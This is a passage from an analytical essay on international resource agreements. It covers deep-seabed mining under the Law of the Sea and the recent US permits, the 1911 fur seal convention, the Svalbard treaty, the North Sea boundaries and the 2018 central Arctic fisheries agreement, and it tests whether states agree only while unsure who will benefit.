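| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Groups of states with particular interests can block a decision |

The last change gave the likely miners lasting protection. Under the new rules, the Authority's 36-member Council votes in chambers. Major consumers, investors in seabed mining and major exporters of the metals each form a chamber of four states, and developing countries make up most of the rest. If the Council has to vote on a substantive matter, it needs a two-thirds majority. A majority in any one chamber can also block the decision, so three investor states can stop a proposal that the other 33 members support.

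Germany joined the Convention in 1994 and Italy in 1995. France, Japan and China followed in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the Convention.

### Low metal prices or market politics

When the UN Secretary-General opened the talks in 1990, he gave two reasons for reconsidering Part XI. Commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century, and governments had turned towards market economics. Both changes happened over the same years, so their effects are difficult to separate.

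Compromise became easier as the prospects for seabed mining receded. Most consortia had wound down their work in the 1980s, and a short nickel boom at the end of the decade did not revive the industry. Pardo's agency would have earned nothing in either 1975 or 1990. A developing country that gave up high fees or a production ceiling in 1994 was therefore losing very little that it could expect to benefit from soon.

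However, the seabed's low expected value was not enough to persuade the countries able to mine it to join. Metal prices were already weak in the mid-1980s, and those countries still stayed out. They joined after the other side had changed the terms. If low expectations had made them indifferent to the terms, they could have accepted the original Part XI and avoided a decade of dispute.

The turn to market policies better explains which clauses disappeared. Compulsory technology sales and production ceilings had been part of a wider campaign for a new international economic order in the 1970s. By 1994 many developing countries were selling state companies and seeking foreign investment, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Governments referred to political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches, in the preamble to the Agreement. The end of the Cold War cannot have started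 the process by itself, because the Group of 77 offered to renegotiate two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

A deadline also helped bring about a compromise. In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would enter into force a year later. Nearly all the ratifying states were developing countries. Without a compromise, they would have had to run and pay for the Authority largely alone, while the countries that produced more than 60 per cent of world output, according to Bräuninger and König, remained free to mine outside it.

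The parties reached agreement by transferring advantages to the states that already expected to do well. Likely miners regained most of the freedom they would have had without a treaty, and also gained a legal title that other members would respect. This looks little like insurance, in which they would have promised everyone an equal share in case they turned out to be the losers. Low expected value made it easier for developing countries to accept these terms, which gives some support to the idea that agreement is easier when there is less to win.

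### Rising demand inside the Authority's system

Interest in nodules revived when carmakers began to need large amounts of nickel and cobalt for batteries. At first, states and companies responded by asking the Authority for rights, which suggests that a higher value was not enough by itself to make them leave the regime. The Authority issued its first exploration contracts in 2001 and has approved 32, most of them after 2010, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Seventeen of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

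The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries held contracts sponsored by the Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga, was one of the most active contractors. In 2022 its partner Allseas lifted about 3,000 tons of nodules in a trial within Nauru's contract area. The company thus developed much of its capability under the regime.

But an exploration contract gives no right to mine commercially, and the Authority had not finished its mining code, the rules for exploitation. In 2021 Nauru used a clause of the 1994 Agreement to demand the code within two years. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline. The longer the delay lasted, the more a company ready to mine stood to gain from another route to commercial mining.

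### The US measures of 2025 and 2026

President Trump offered such a route on 24 April 2025. His executive order, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025), instructs the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law. The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary within days, and at least half a dozen other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that companies hold or seek American rights to areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equal to about half of what the Authority has put under contract there. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's contract areas, and some with areas it has reserved for developing countries under the parallel system.

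In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. The Metals Company's subsidiary did so the next day. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the subsidiary also increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, including parts of the areas its sister companies hold under contracts with the Authority.

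NOAA has yet to issue a commercial permit. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that in May the agency certified a separate application from the company to explore 122,000 square kilometres. Certification means that the applicant appears qualified and its plan appears adequate, but it does not grant a licence. In September conservation groups sued over the certification, arguing in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had withheld documents from the public.

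NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application for commercial mining. If NOAA certifies it, an environmental impact statement and more public comments must follow before the agency can issue a permit, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), which takes the timetable from a company filing. A NOAA official told an industry conference that the first commercial permit would come within twelve months, Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. The government has also sold leases off American Samoa (Inside Climate News, *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre*, 2026), but these cover American waters, not the international seabed.

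### Value, capability and fear of China

When Trump signed his seabed mining order in April 2025, the metals in the Clarion-Clipperton nodules had become more valuable to the US government, even though nickel and cobalt were selling for far less than in 2022. China refines most of the world's cobalt, and the order stresses supplies that a foreign adversary cannot control. Scientists had known about the nodules for decades, so a new discovery did not prompt the order. Nor has anyone shown that mining is profitable, since no commercial seabed mine has opened anywhere.

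The evidence that better technology mattered is stronger. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026) quotes NOAA justifying its new rule by citing a "vast improvement" in the technology and the industry's readiness to mine. But NOAA was defending its own policy, and the company had an interest in repeating that defense. The company is still working on its commercial collection system.

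More capable machines also do not make the United States the leader. The company that is furthest along is Canadian and relied on a Swiss-based partner for its trial. The aims of Trump's order include "rapidly developing domestic capabilities" and countering China's growing influence over seabed minerals, which are the aims of a government that fears falling behind. According to the insurance argument, such a government should value a sharing regime more because it might need a share, but the United States tried to get ahead instead. The order does request a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism is feasible, but this falls far short of accepting the Authority's mechanism.

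This choice was easy because the United States had no treaty commitment to leave and already had a law under which NOAA had issued four exploration licences in 1984. NOAA maintains that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, much as the government argued in the 1980s. American companies had held back because mining was unprofitable and their title would have been doubtful, so describing the order as the end of a long period of American restraint is misleading. The main change in 2025 was in the policy of one government, which was worried about China and faced an Authority that still had no mining code.

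### What members of the Convention have done

The United States never joined the Convention, so its conduct is weak evidence about whether states keep such agreements once they know who will benefit. Its conduct is slightly better evidence about the 1970 declaration, which the United States voted for. The declaration rules out claims incompatible with the future regime, but it is a General Assembly declaration, not a treaty.

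The Convention has 172 parties, including China, Japan, Russia and most of Europe. None of them is known to accept applications for mining in international waters outside the Authority, and no company has yet applied to the Authority for a right to mine. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities have disputed the legality of the American route. This behavior fits Levy and colleagues' standard for a regime that still works, although the parties have so far given up little by following the rule because nobody is mining.

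Members agree much less about what should come next. In March 2026 the Council again failed to finish the mining code. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists benefit-sharing, liability and environmental compensation among the unresolved issues. Members have had a principle of sharing for more than four decades but have not decided how to apply it. The Authority's annual session ended in late July without a code, and more than 45 countries now support a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). They cite concern about damage to the marine environment, not uncertainty over who would profit.

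The Authority's dispute with The Metals Company tests the regime more directly. The Authority has opened an inquiry into whether the company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries breached their contracts by supporting the American plan. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the Convention's court for such cases. The Chamber issued its first orders on 18 July 2026 without settling the dispute (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That same month, the Authority's Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract. The company evidently still thinks these contracts are worth defending in court, even while it asks the US government for rights to some of the same seabed.

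The Convention forbids its members to recognize rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. A smelter in Japan has already processed nodules for The Metals Company, but these came from the trial that the Authority had allowed. If NOAA issues a permit and the company ships nodules mined under it to a member state, that government will face a harder test, because it will have to choose between following the rule and accepting the nodules.

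## Fur seals in 1911 and Svalbard in 1920: agreements with known stakes

The North Pacific fur seal agreement of 1911 and the Svalbard treaty of 1920 test the claim that states agree only while they do not know who will benefit. Hunters had been killing the seals for more than a century before four governments agreed on rules, and companies had mined coal on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, for years before states settled its status. By contrast, nobody was mining the deep seabed when governments first agreed to share it. Oran Young and Gail Osherenko later included the fur seal and Svalbard agreements in a comparative study of polar regimes.

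### Why hunting at sea was destroying the herds

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea but breed on a few islands. In 1911 the United States owned the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, where the largest herd bred. Russia owned the Commander Islands, and Japan held Robben Island, which it had taken from Russia in 1905. Canada had no breeding islands, but its schooners hunted seals in open water, as did Japan's. Britain negotiated on Canada's behalf.

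Hunting seals at sea, or pelagic sealing, was wasteful. On the islands, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females. At sea they could not tell the sexes apart, and they killed many mothers that were feeding far from shore. The mothers' pups then starved on the beach, and their unborn pups died with them. Many of the seals they shot also sank before a boat could reach them.

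The United States tried to stop this by seizing Canadian ships, but in 1893 an arbitration tribunal ruled that it had no right to protect seals on the high seas. The tribunal's limits on hunting bound only the United States and Britain, so Japanese ships could still hunt as close as three miles to the Pribilofs. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it needed Britain's consent, and Britain refused.

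By the early twentieth century the decline of the herds had become a crisis, according to Young (1989), in *The Arctic in World Affairs*. Canada's fleet and catch had both shrunk. The United States reached a separate settlement with Britain in February 1911, and all four governments signed a convention that July.

### How the island owners paid the others to stop

*The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) bans pelagic sealing north of the 30th parallel, except for traditional hunting by indigenous people in small boats. In return, each government that owned breeding islands promised the others a percentage of the skins that its hunters took on land:

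| Herd | Owner keeps | Canada | Japan | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pribilof Islands (United States) | 70% | 15% | 15% | – | 0% |
| Commander Islands (Russia) | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0% | – |
| Robben Island (Japan) | 70% | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

If American hunters took 10,000 skins on the Pribilofs, the United States would deliver 1,500 to Canada and 1,500 to Japan and keep 7,000. The shares applied to value as well as number, so the United States could not hand over only the worst skins.

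Suppose, using invented figures, that continued hunting at sea would soon have reduced the yearly total from this herd to 4,000 skins, with 2,000 for the United States and 1,000 each for Canada and Japan. With the treaty, the United States gets 5,000 more skins, and Canada and Japan each get 500 more without paying for ships and crews. All three would sign even if they knew these figures exactly. The gain comes from avoiding costs, so it doesn't depend on anyone being unsure of their position.

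The payments also had to be credible while the herd was still small. The United States agreed to advance $200,000 each to Britain and Japan and to recover the money from their later shares. It also guaranteed each country at least 1,000 skins a year. On a harvest of 5,000, it would therefore have kept 3,000 instead of 3,500. If it stopped commercial killing, it owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could also recover later, unless the herd fell below 100,000.

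Russia and Japan could suspend killing for the first five years. After that, they normally had to kill at least 5 per cent of their herds annually, so they could not avoid paying by leaving the seals alone.

Other clauses made cheating harder. Any party's navy could arrest a ship that broke the ban, although the ship's own government would try the crew. The parties also closed their ports to pelagic sealers and banned imports of skins from the protected herds unless the island owners had certified them. London was the main market for sealskins, so a ship under the flag of a fifth country would have struggled to sell its catch.

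The governments knew which of them owned islands and which sent out fleets. Japan probably stood to profit most from a few more years of unrestricted hunting, because its ships could hunt closer to the Pribilofs than Canada's. It gave up that hunting for a share of the American and Russian harvests. The United States, which owned the most valuable herd, gave up nearly a third of the skins taken from it. The convention is therefore a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, that uncertainty about the winner is necessary.

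### Recovery, the end in 1941 and the return in 1957

American officials counted about 216,000 seals on the Pribilofs in 1912 and estimated the herd at around two million by 1940. The later figure is rough because it relied heavily on assumed growth rates, but the herd had clearly recovered. Both the ban on pelagic sealing and a five-year halt to commercial killing on the islands, which Congress imposed in 1912, contributed to the recovery.

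The convention ran for fifteen years and then continued until a party gave twelve months' notice. Japan could have left in December 1926. It stayed for nearly fifteen more years, while the herd became much more valuable to anyone willing to hunt at sea again. Japan gave notice in October 1940, which ended the convention a year later.

Japan's stated reason for leaving the convention was that the growing herd was eating fish its fishermen needed. Relations with the United States were also collapsing, and the two countries were at war within weeks of the convention's end. Japan may also have hoped to profit from hunting at sea, but it had known since 1911 that it could, so new certainty about who would benefit is a poor explanation for its departure.

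From 1942 the United States and Canada continued under their own agreement, which gave Canada 20 per cent of the Pribilof skins. In 1957 they joined Japan and the Soviet Union in the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which renewed the ban on pelagic sealing and created a commission to coordinate research. Canada and Japan again received 15 per cent each from both the American and the Soviet harvests. Japan no longer owned a breeding island, because the Soviet Union had taken Robben Island in 1945. But it could still send ships to hunt seals at sea, so the other parties had reason to give it a share.

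That regime lapsed after the US Senate failed to ratify a 1984 protocol extending it by four years. Young connects this to the growing influence of animal protection groups, which opposed any regime that allowed commercial killing. The herd was declining again by then, and scientists disagreed about why. The regime had lasted through the herd's earlier recovery, but it ended partly because many Americans no longer wanted the seals harvested.

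### Who was mining Svalbard

Svalbard presented a different problem, because coal does not disappear when rivals compete for it. Between 1890 and 1920, individuals, companies and states made more than 100 claims to land there, according to The Arctic Institute's *Svalbard's Extractive Economy Report 2023* (2023). Many came to nothing. The British Northern Exploration Company at one point claimed 10,000 square kilometres but never produced a substantial amount of anything, according to the University Centre in Svalbard's *The industrialization of Svalbard* (2022).

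Before the First World War, only the American-owned Arctic Coal Company had a sizeable mine on Svalbard. It could produce up to 50,000 tons of coal a year and employed 200 to 300 people in winter. But most of the archipelago's miners were Norwegian.

No state governed Svalbard. Companies paid no tax there, but they had no court to confirm their title to a coalfield or settle a dispute with a neighbour or striking workers. In 1907 Norway proposed an international solution that would leave the islands without a sovereign. Arlov (2022) recounts in *Mining for Sovereignty* that Norway soon offered to administer the islands on everyone's behalf, which Sweden and Russia recognized as an attempt to gain control.

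The three countries instead drafted a plan at conferences in Kristiania (now Oslo) in 1910 and 1912. They would share the administration and courts and take turns running them. A larger conference rejected the plan as impractical in the summer of 1914. The United States and Germany wanted a part in governing the islands, which Russia opposed, according to *The Svalbard Treaty*, an account by the Norwegian parliament. The delegates had found no alternative when war broke out.

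The war then changed who owned the mines. Shipping became dangerous and spare parts scarce, so the Arctic Coal Company closed its mine in 1915. A group of Norwegian banks and investors bought it the following year, after its owner, John Munroe Longyear, had used a Swedish offer to put pressure on them. Norway's prime minister put 150,000 kroner of his own money into the purchase. By the early 1920s the main mines were in these hands:

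| Place | Company | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Longyearbyen | Store Norske | Norwegian, with Longyear as the largest shareholder |
| Ny-Ålesund | Kings Bay | Norwegian |
| Hiorthhamn | De Norske Kulfelter | Norwegian |
| Bear Island | Bjørnøen | Norwegian |
| Sveagruvan | Spetsbergens Svenska Kolfält | Swedish |
| Barentsburg | A Dutch company | Dutch |
| Grumant | An Anglo-Russian company | British and Russian |

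### What the Paris Peace Conference made possible

In April 1919 Norway told the peace conference that it wanted sovereignty over Svalbard. Norway had stayed neutral in the war but had lost about half of its merchant fleet, and when the government consulted Norwegian shipowners about compensation, they advised it to seek the islands. The conference appointed a commission from the victorious great powers. Stortinget reports that the commission's members were impressed by how Norway had handled its neutrality, and they unanimously supported its claim, subject to conditions.

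The peace conference also changed who took part in the negotiations. Germany had lost the war and Russia was in a civil war, so neither was present to block the plan. France and the United States supported Norway, and both had larger matters to settle in Paris. Longyear still had money in the Norwegian mine, so American private interests were no longer a reason to seek American control. The commission worked from a draft that Norway's envoy wrote in three days with a Norwegian law professor and a French legal adviser.

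Nine states signed *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) in February 1920. It recognizes Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" but attaches conditions that would be unusual in any other part of a country:

| Subject | Norway's obligation |
|---|---|
| Access | People and companies from every party may enter, fish, hunt, trade and mine on equal terms |
| Property | Norway recognizes existing rights and grants new ones without discrimination |
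| Taxes | It spends them only on Svalbard, and its duty on exported minerals cannot exceed 1 per cent of their value |
| Military use | It builds no fortifications and allows no naval bases, and nobody may use the islands for war |

The 1920 Svalbard Treaty gave Russian companies the same rights as companies from the signatory countries until the Russian government could join. Norway obtained German and Soviet acceptance before assuming sovereignty in August 1925.

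The Norwegian government objected to the extensive rights for foreigners when it saw the draft. Its envoy replied that Norway would not get sovereignty without them. Members of parliament later also objected to these rights. These objections show that Norway accepted equal access to obtain the islands, rather than because it thought it might need such access itself.

Norway then spent heavily to secure its lead. Coal prices fell after the war, and between 1920 and 1926 a government committee administered about 20 million kroner in support for Norwegian mining companies. The government also spent a million kroner buying out German and British claims that conflicted with Norwegian ones, which settled private disputes that might have taken years to litigate under the treaty alone.

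Svalbard is a less demanding test than the fur seals because Norway, the leading state, received the main prize. It gave up a right it did not yet have, the right to exclude others. The other signatories still agreed to the regime, though they knew Norway would benefit most. Seven years of diplomacy had failed before the war, when nobody knew which state would gain control. The war changed so much else that this doesn't prove a clear leader helped, but it does show that agreement became possible after the outcome had become less uncertain.

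### Snow crab and the limits of the bargain

The Svalbard regime has survived a world war and the Cold War, and Russian companies still mine coal at Barentsburg. It is less clear whether equal access covers resources that nobody had in mind in 1920. Coastal states then controlled only a narrow strip of sea, but since the Second World War they have gained exclusive rights to the resources of the continental shelf, the seabed that extends beyond their territorial waters.

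Scientists first recorded snow crab in the Barents Sea in the 1990s, and a commercial fishery developed in the 2010s. Norway allows only Norwegian vessels to catch the crab on its shelf. A Latvian company, SIA North Star, had an EU permit for its ship Senator, but the Norwegian coast guard ordered the ship ashore in 2017.

In 2019 the Supreme Court of Norway held that snow crab is a sedentary species, meaning that it lives in constant contact with the seabed and belongs to the state that controls the continental shelf. The company's side in the dispute called this a radical change in Norway's position, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Relevance of Other Rules of International Law in Investment Arbitration* (2024).

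The other question was whether the treaty gives foreigners equal rights on that shelf. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-491-P* (2023) sets out the company's argument that Norway has the shelf only because it has the islands, so the conditions on the islands should apply there too. Otherwise, the company argued, Norway would have greater rights on the seabed than on land. Norway replied that Articles 2 and 3 apply only to the islands and their territorial waters, which now extend 12 nautical miles.

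The court unanimously ruled for Norway. Offshore Engineer's *In Case Affecting Oil, Norway Supreme Court Says EU Ships Cannot Fish* notes that its reasoning could also matter for oil and minerals. The company and its owner also sought damages under an investment treaty between Latvia and Norway. The arbitrators dismissed all their claims and ordered them to pay nearly $600,000 in arbitration costs and more than 800,000 euros towards Norway's legal fees, according to Law360's *ICSID Rejects Latvian Snow Crab Investors’ Claims Against Norway* (2024). The claimants then applied to annul the award, and Kingdom of Norway's *Norway’s Rejoinder on Annulment* (2025) shows that the annulment case was still under way in August 2025.

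Neither decision settles the treaty's meaning for the other parties, because a Norwegian court cannot bind foreign governments. Several of those governments reject Norway's view, but they accept its sovereignty over Svalbard and, like Norway, argue from the treaty's text. The regime therefore still works by the standards of Levy and colleagues.

The dispute nevertheless shows that uncertainty over who will benefit from a new resource does not always lead to fair rules. The negotiators of 1920 could not have known who would profit from the continental shelf, because the legal concept did not exist. They wrote no rules for it, and Norway, which holds sovereignty, has interpreted that omission in its own favour.

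### What took the place of ignorance

When the parties already know their positions, a side payment can replace a veil of uncertainty by giving the party that would otherwise lose enough to make signing worthwhile. In Finus and Pintassilgo's pollution models, such payments could also keep three fully informed countries in an agreement.

The fur seal convention suited this method unusually well. Officials could count the skins, the owners controlled the harvest, and each payment continued only as long as the regime did. A country whose fleet returned to sea would risk its future share. In the Svalbard bargain, the parties mostly exchanged rights instead of money. Norway cared most about sovereignty and the others about access, so each could give up what it valued less.

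The small number of parties also helped. In 1911, four governments controlled the islands, the main fleets and the London market. They were few enough to negotiate individual percentages, though a single essential party could still block an agreement, as Britain did in 1897. On Svalbard, the great powers at the peace conference made most of the decisions, and dozens of states joined later on the same terms.

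The threat of losing the resource explains the seal agreement better than the Svalbard agreement. Rival sealers were destroying the seals they competed for, whereas rival coal miners on Svalbard mainly lacked secure title and a way to resolve disputes. That problem had not been serious enough to produce an agreement before 1914. The peace conference probably made one possible by letting governments settle Svalbard as a small part of a larger bargain.

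### Whether doubt about future yields rescues the claim

A defender of the argument can reply that the parties were still uncertain. Nobody knew in 1911 how fast the seals would recover or what their skins would sell for. The minimum shares and the rules for suspending the harvest show that the negotiators took this uncertainty seriously. In 1920 nobody knew how much coal or other minerals Svalbard held, and within a few years the mining companies were close to collapse.

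The parties were uncertain about the value of the harvest, however, but they knew who would own it and who would receive a share. If the Pribilof harvest was 50,000 skins instead of 10,000, Canada would receive 7,500 instead of 1,500, and the United States would still be the owner giving up a share. The percentages let the parties agree without predicting the harvest, but they gave the United States no reason to wonder whether it might need Canada's share.

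The reply is somewhat better for Svalbard. Italy and Japan had no important mines there, and British or American companies might have returned, so the right of equal access was partly insurance for governments that could not tell which of their citizens would use it. But Norway knew that it would have to grant this access, and the other states knew that they were giving up any chance of sovereignty.

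The fur seal convention is a counterexample to the claim that frontier agreements require uncertainty about who would gain most. Counting doubt about future yields as enough uncertainty would protect the claim, but then no agreement could count against it, because no government has ever known exactly what a fishery or a mine would produce over the life of a treaty.

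## The North Sea in 1965 and the central Arctic Ocean in 2018: agreements before discovery

In 1965 Norway agreed with Britain and Denmark on how to divide the seabed, before anyone had found oil there. Four years later a drilling crew found a giant oilfield on the Norwegian side of the line. In 2018 nine states and the European Union agreed to keep their fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean, where nobody had fished commercially. Nobody has yet found a valuable fish stock there, so only the North Sea agreements have been tested by a discovery.

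### What the negotiators knew about North Sea oil

In 1958 the Norwegian foreign ministry asked the country's geological survey what might lie under the sea. The survey replied that one could disregard the possibility of coal, oil or sulphur on the continental shelf along the coast, according to Krogh's *50 år med oljevirksomhet!* (2014). The letter gave the assessment of only one geologist, according to the Norwegian geology magazine Geo365, though it later became famous as the verdict of Norway's geologists.

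The discovery of the huge Groningen gas field in the Netherlands a year later raised the possibility that similar rocks continued under the sea. In 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum asked Norway for the exclusive right to explore its entire shelf. Phillips's geologists thought the source rocks for oil and gas very probably extended further north than people had first assumed. The company could also see that the existing legal rules would give Norway and Britain the largest areas, as the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Norway declares sovereignty over continental shelf* (2019) recounts.

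So the negotiators could foresee who would get the most seabed but not who would get the most oil, because nobody knew which side of a future boundary an oilfield would be on. Few people in 1965 believed there was anything valuable under the seabed, according to Trude Meland and Geir Mossige Johannesen of the Norwegian Petroleum Museum.

### How Norway obtained the median line

The Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf (1958) gave each coastal state rights over the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that where the resources could be exploited. If two states faced each other across a shelf and had not agreed on a boundary, the boundary was the median line, which is equally far from both coasts at every point, unless special circumstances justified a different one.

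Norway had a weakness under these rules. The Norwegian Trench, an undersea valley 300 to 400 metres deep, runs close to its south-west coast. A strict reading of the depth limit would have ended Norway's shelf at the near side of the trench. Much of the seabed beyond it, including the site of the later discovery, could then have gone to Denmark, as Gjerde explains in *Could Ekofisk have been Danish?*

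Jens Evensen, Norway's chief negotiator, wanted to settle with Denmark first and use the result as a precedent. The Danes held back because they were also negotiating with West Germany, which rejected the median line. Britain then offered Norway talks based on the median line. In Geo365's *Ekofisk kunne vært dansk*, Fredrik Hagemann, a former head of Norway's petroleum directorate, recalls that the British were in a hurry to start exploring and made little fuss about the line, given the 1958 letter. They treated the trench as an accidental feature of the seabed. They even let Norway measure from the outermost rocks along its coast, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *UK-Norwegian boundary treaty* (2017).

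Britain signed its agreement with Norway on 10 March 1965, and Denmark signed on 8 December. In 1964 the Danes had asked for a secret addition that would let them cancel the agreement if they did not get a median line with Germany. A Norwegian diplomat who took part in the talks called the request an affront, although newspaper sources later said that Evensen had long been willing to accept it. The published *Agreement between Denmark and Norway* (1965) contains no such clause and no expiry date.

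Together the agreements gave Norway about 131,000 square kilometres of seabed. They partitioned the seabed rather than creating a sharing or freezing regime, so each state could drill on its own side immediately and keep everything it found there.

Article 4 of the 1965 agreement between the United Kingdom and Norway set out the one exception, for fields that crossed the line. The two governments would seek to agree on how to exploit such a field most effectively and how to divide the proceeds.

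### Ekofisk and the Danish response

The first well on the Norwegian shelf, in 1966, was dry. A find in 1967 did not look profitable to develop at the time, according to Norskpetroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*. By 1969 companies had drilled more than 30 wells without a commercial discovery, and Phillips asked to be released from the last well it was obliged to drill. The Norwegian authorities said it would have to pay for the well anyway. Since Phillips was also paying for the rig, it drilled, and on 25 October 1969 it struck oil at Ekofisk, near the point where the Norwegian, Danish and British sectors meet.

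The field was one of the largest yet found at sea, and it made clear that Norway had gained more than Denmark from the line between them. Danes told a story that their foreign minister, Per Hækkerup, had given the area away while drunk. Gjerde accepts that Hækkerup was drunk in Oslo but calls the rest a myth, since the two countries held many negotiating sessions.

Denmark nevertheless kept to the line. Hagemann says that the Danes later wanted to renegotiate "but they lost". This is one man's recollection, and even if he is right, asking for new talks did not breach the agreement.

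The most important reason was probably that the division was complete, so Norway could license companies, drill and collect taxes without Denmark doing anything further. Denmark could have gained a share of Ekofisk only by persuading Norway to give one up or by sending rigs into waters that Norway controlled. According to the unravelling argument, the winner will abandon an agreement, but Norway was the winner and benefited from keeping this one as it was.

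Denmark also had a poor legal case. A state can sometimes escape a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but not if the treaty sets a boundary. The International Court of Justice held in 1978 that a continental shelf boundary has the same "element of stability and permanence" as a border on land. Norway later quoted this passage against Denmark in a dispute over waters off the island of Jan Mayen (*Maritime Delimitation in the Area between Greenland and Jan Mayen*, 1993). Denmark argued there that the 1965 agreement applied only to the North Sea, but did not try to undo the line.

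Denmark and Norway were also close neighbours and NATO allies with many shared interests. Their good relations surely made a confrontation less attractive, but it is hard to tell how much they mattered, because the law and Norway's possession of the field also discouraged one. Denmark had also decreed in 1963 that its boundaries would follow the median line in the absence of an agreement, and it was defending that principle against Germany. Gjerde notes that Norway's long coast would have put it in a strong position even if Denmark had reopened the talks on another principle.

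### A harder test with Britain

Britain was more powerful than Denmark, and it faced a new decision after the discoveries. Its 1965 line with Norway stopped at about 61°44′ north because neither government had seen a need to go further. By the mid-1970s companies had found several large fields and the price of oil had soared. *Contentious Cartography*, a conference paper from 2026, describes intense criticism within the British government of the 1965 decision to concede a median line. The critics thought Britain should have used the Geneva Convention to confine Norway to a negligible strip of shelf along its coast. In 1975 the Cabinet accepted the precedent anyway, and in 1978 the two countries extended the median line northwards.

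Britain applied an old rule to new seabed when it knew far more about what was at stake. But it was hardly a loser, since it had large fields of its own. A dispute would also have put the existing boundary in doubt for the companies working on both sides.

Britain and Norway's handling of the Frigg gas field comes closer to being evidence about sharing than their 1965 boundary agreement does. Drillers found the field in 1971, and it straddled the boundary. Under a treaty of 1976 the two countries developed it as a single unit, with about 61 per cent of the gas going to Norway and the rest to Britain. They agreed on these shares after the discovery, using estimates of how much gas lay on each side, so neither needed the treaty as insurance against finding little gas. Both benefited by avoiding paying for wells and platforms whose main purpose would have been to extract the gas before the other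 country could.

### Why Germany got a better line

West Germany had accepted equidistance only close to shore. Its treaties with the Netherlands and Denmark in 1964 and 1965 set only the first 25 to 30 nautical miles of each boundary.

The shape of Germany's North Sea coast explains the refusal. It curves inwards, between Danish and Dutch coasts that bulge outwards. The two equidistance lines would therefore have bent towards each other and met not far from land, cutting Germany off from the open sea. Germany would have had 23,600 square kilometres, considerably less than either neighbour, according to *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (Oude Elferink, 2013).

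The three governments took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in February 1969 by eleven votes to six. Germany had signed the Geneva Convention but never ratified it, so the convention's equidistance rule did not bind it, and equidistance was not a rule of customary law either. The court also rejected Germany's demand for a "just and equitable share" of the whole shelf. According to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the judges thought that each state already had an inherent right to the extension of its own land under the sea, so the task was to find the boundaries, not to share out the area. The parties had to settle those boundaries themselves by applying equitable principles.

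Germany at first sought well over 40,000 square kilometres, but in January 1971 it settled for slightly less than the 36,700 it had outlined in court. Oude Elferink attributes this restraint mainly to warnings from Denmark and the Netherlands that relations would suffer, which carried weight because Germany had occupied both countries in the Second World War. The two neighbours also avoided ceding the areas with the best oil prospects. Several promising wells that a Danish concession holder had drilled stayed on the Danish side.

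By then Ekofisk had been discovered, and Denmark had made a discovery in its own waters in 1966. The three states still agreed on new boundaries, although they knew much more about where the oil might be than Norway's neighbours had in 1965. They could base their negotiations on the court's judgment and Germany's claim.

The settlement also changed boundaries that other states had considered finished, because a division is final only for the states that accepted it. Denmark and the Netherlands had agreed in 1966 on a line between them that ran through seabed Germany now received, and Britain had to adjust its boundaries with both. If Norway had agreed to Denmark's secret exit clause, the judgment would have given Denmark grounds to cancel the 1965 agreement a few months before Phillips found Ekofisk.

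### Ten parties and an ocean without a fishery

The central Arctic agreement postpones commercial fishing without dividing anything among its parties. It covers about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole, an area somewhat larger than the Mediterranean. Canada, Denmark (on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Norway, Russia and the United States, whose fishing zones surround these waters, signed it in October 2018 with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. It entered into force on 25 June 2021.

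Under the 2018 agreement, each party may let its ships fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean only under the rules of a regional fisheries organization or under interim measures that the parties adopt by consensus. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already covers a small wedge of the area, but most of it has no other fisheries rules. The agreement therefore freezes commercial fishing for most practical purposes, although it is not an absolute ban.

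In a declaration of July 2015, the five coastal states said that commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean was unlikely to begin soon, but that the loss of sea ice and the lack of scientific knowledge called for caution. By 2018, a large part of these waters was free of ice in some summers. In the preamble to that year's agreement, all ten parties repeated that fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. They thought it too early to create a full fisheries organization, but they wanted to prevent unregulated fishing from starting in the meantime.

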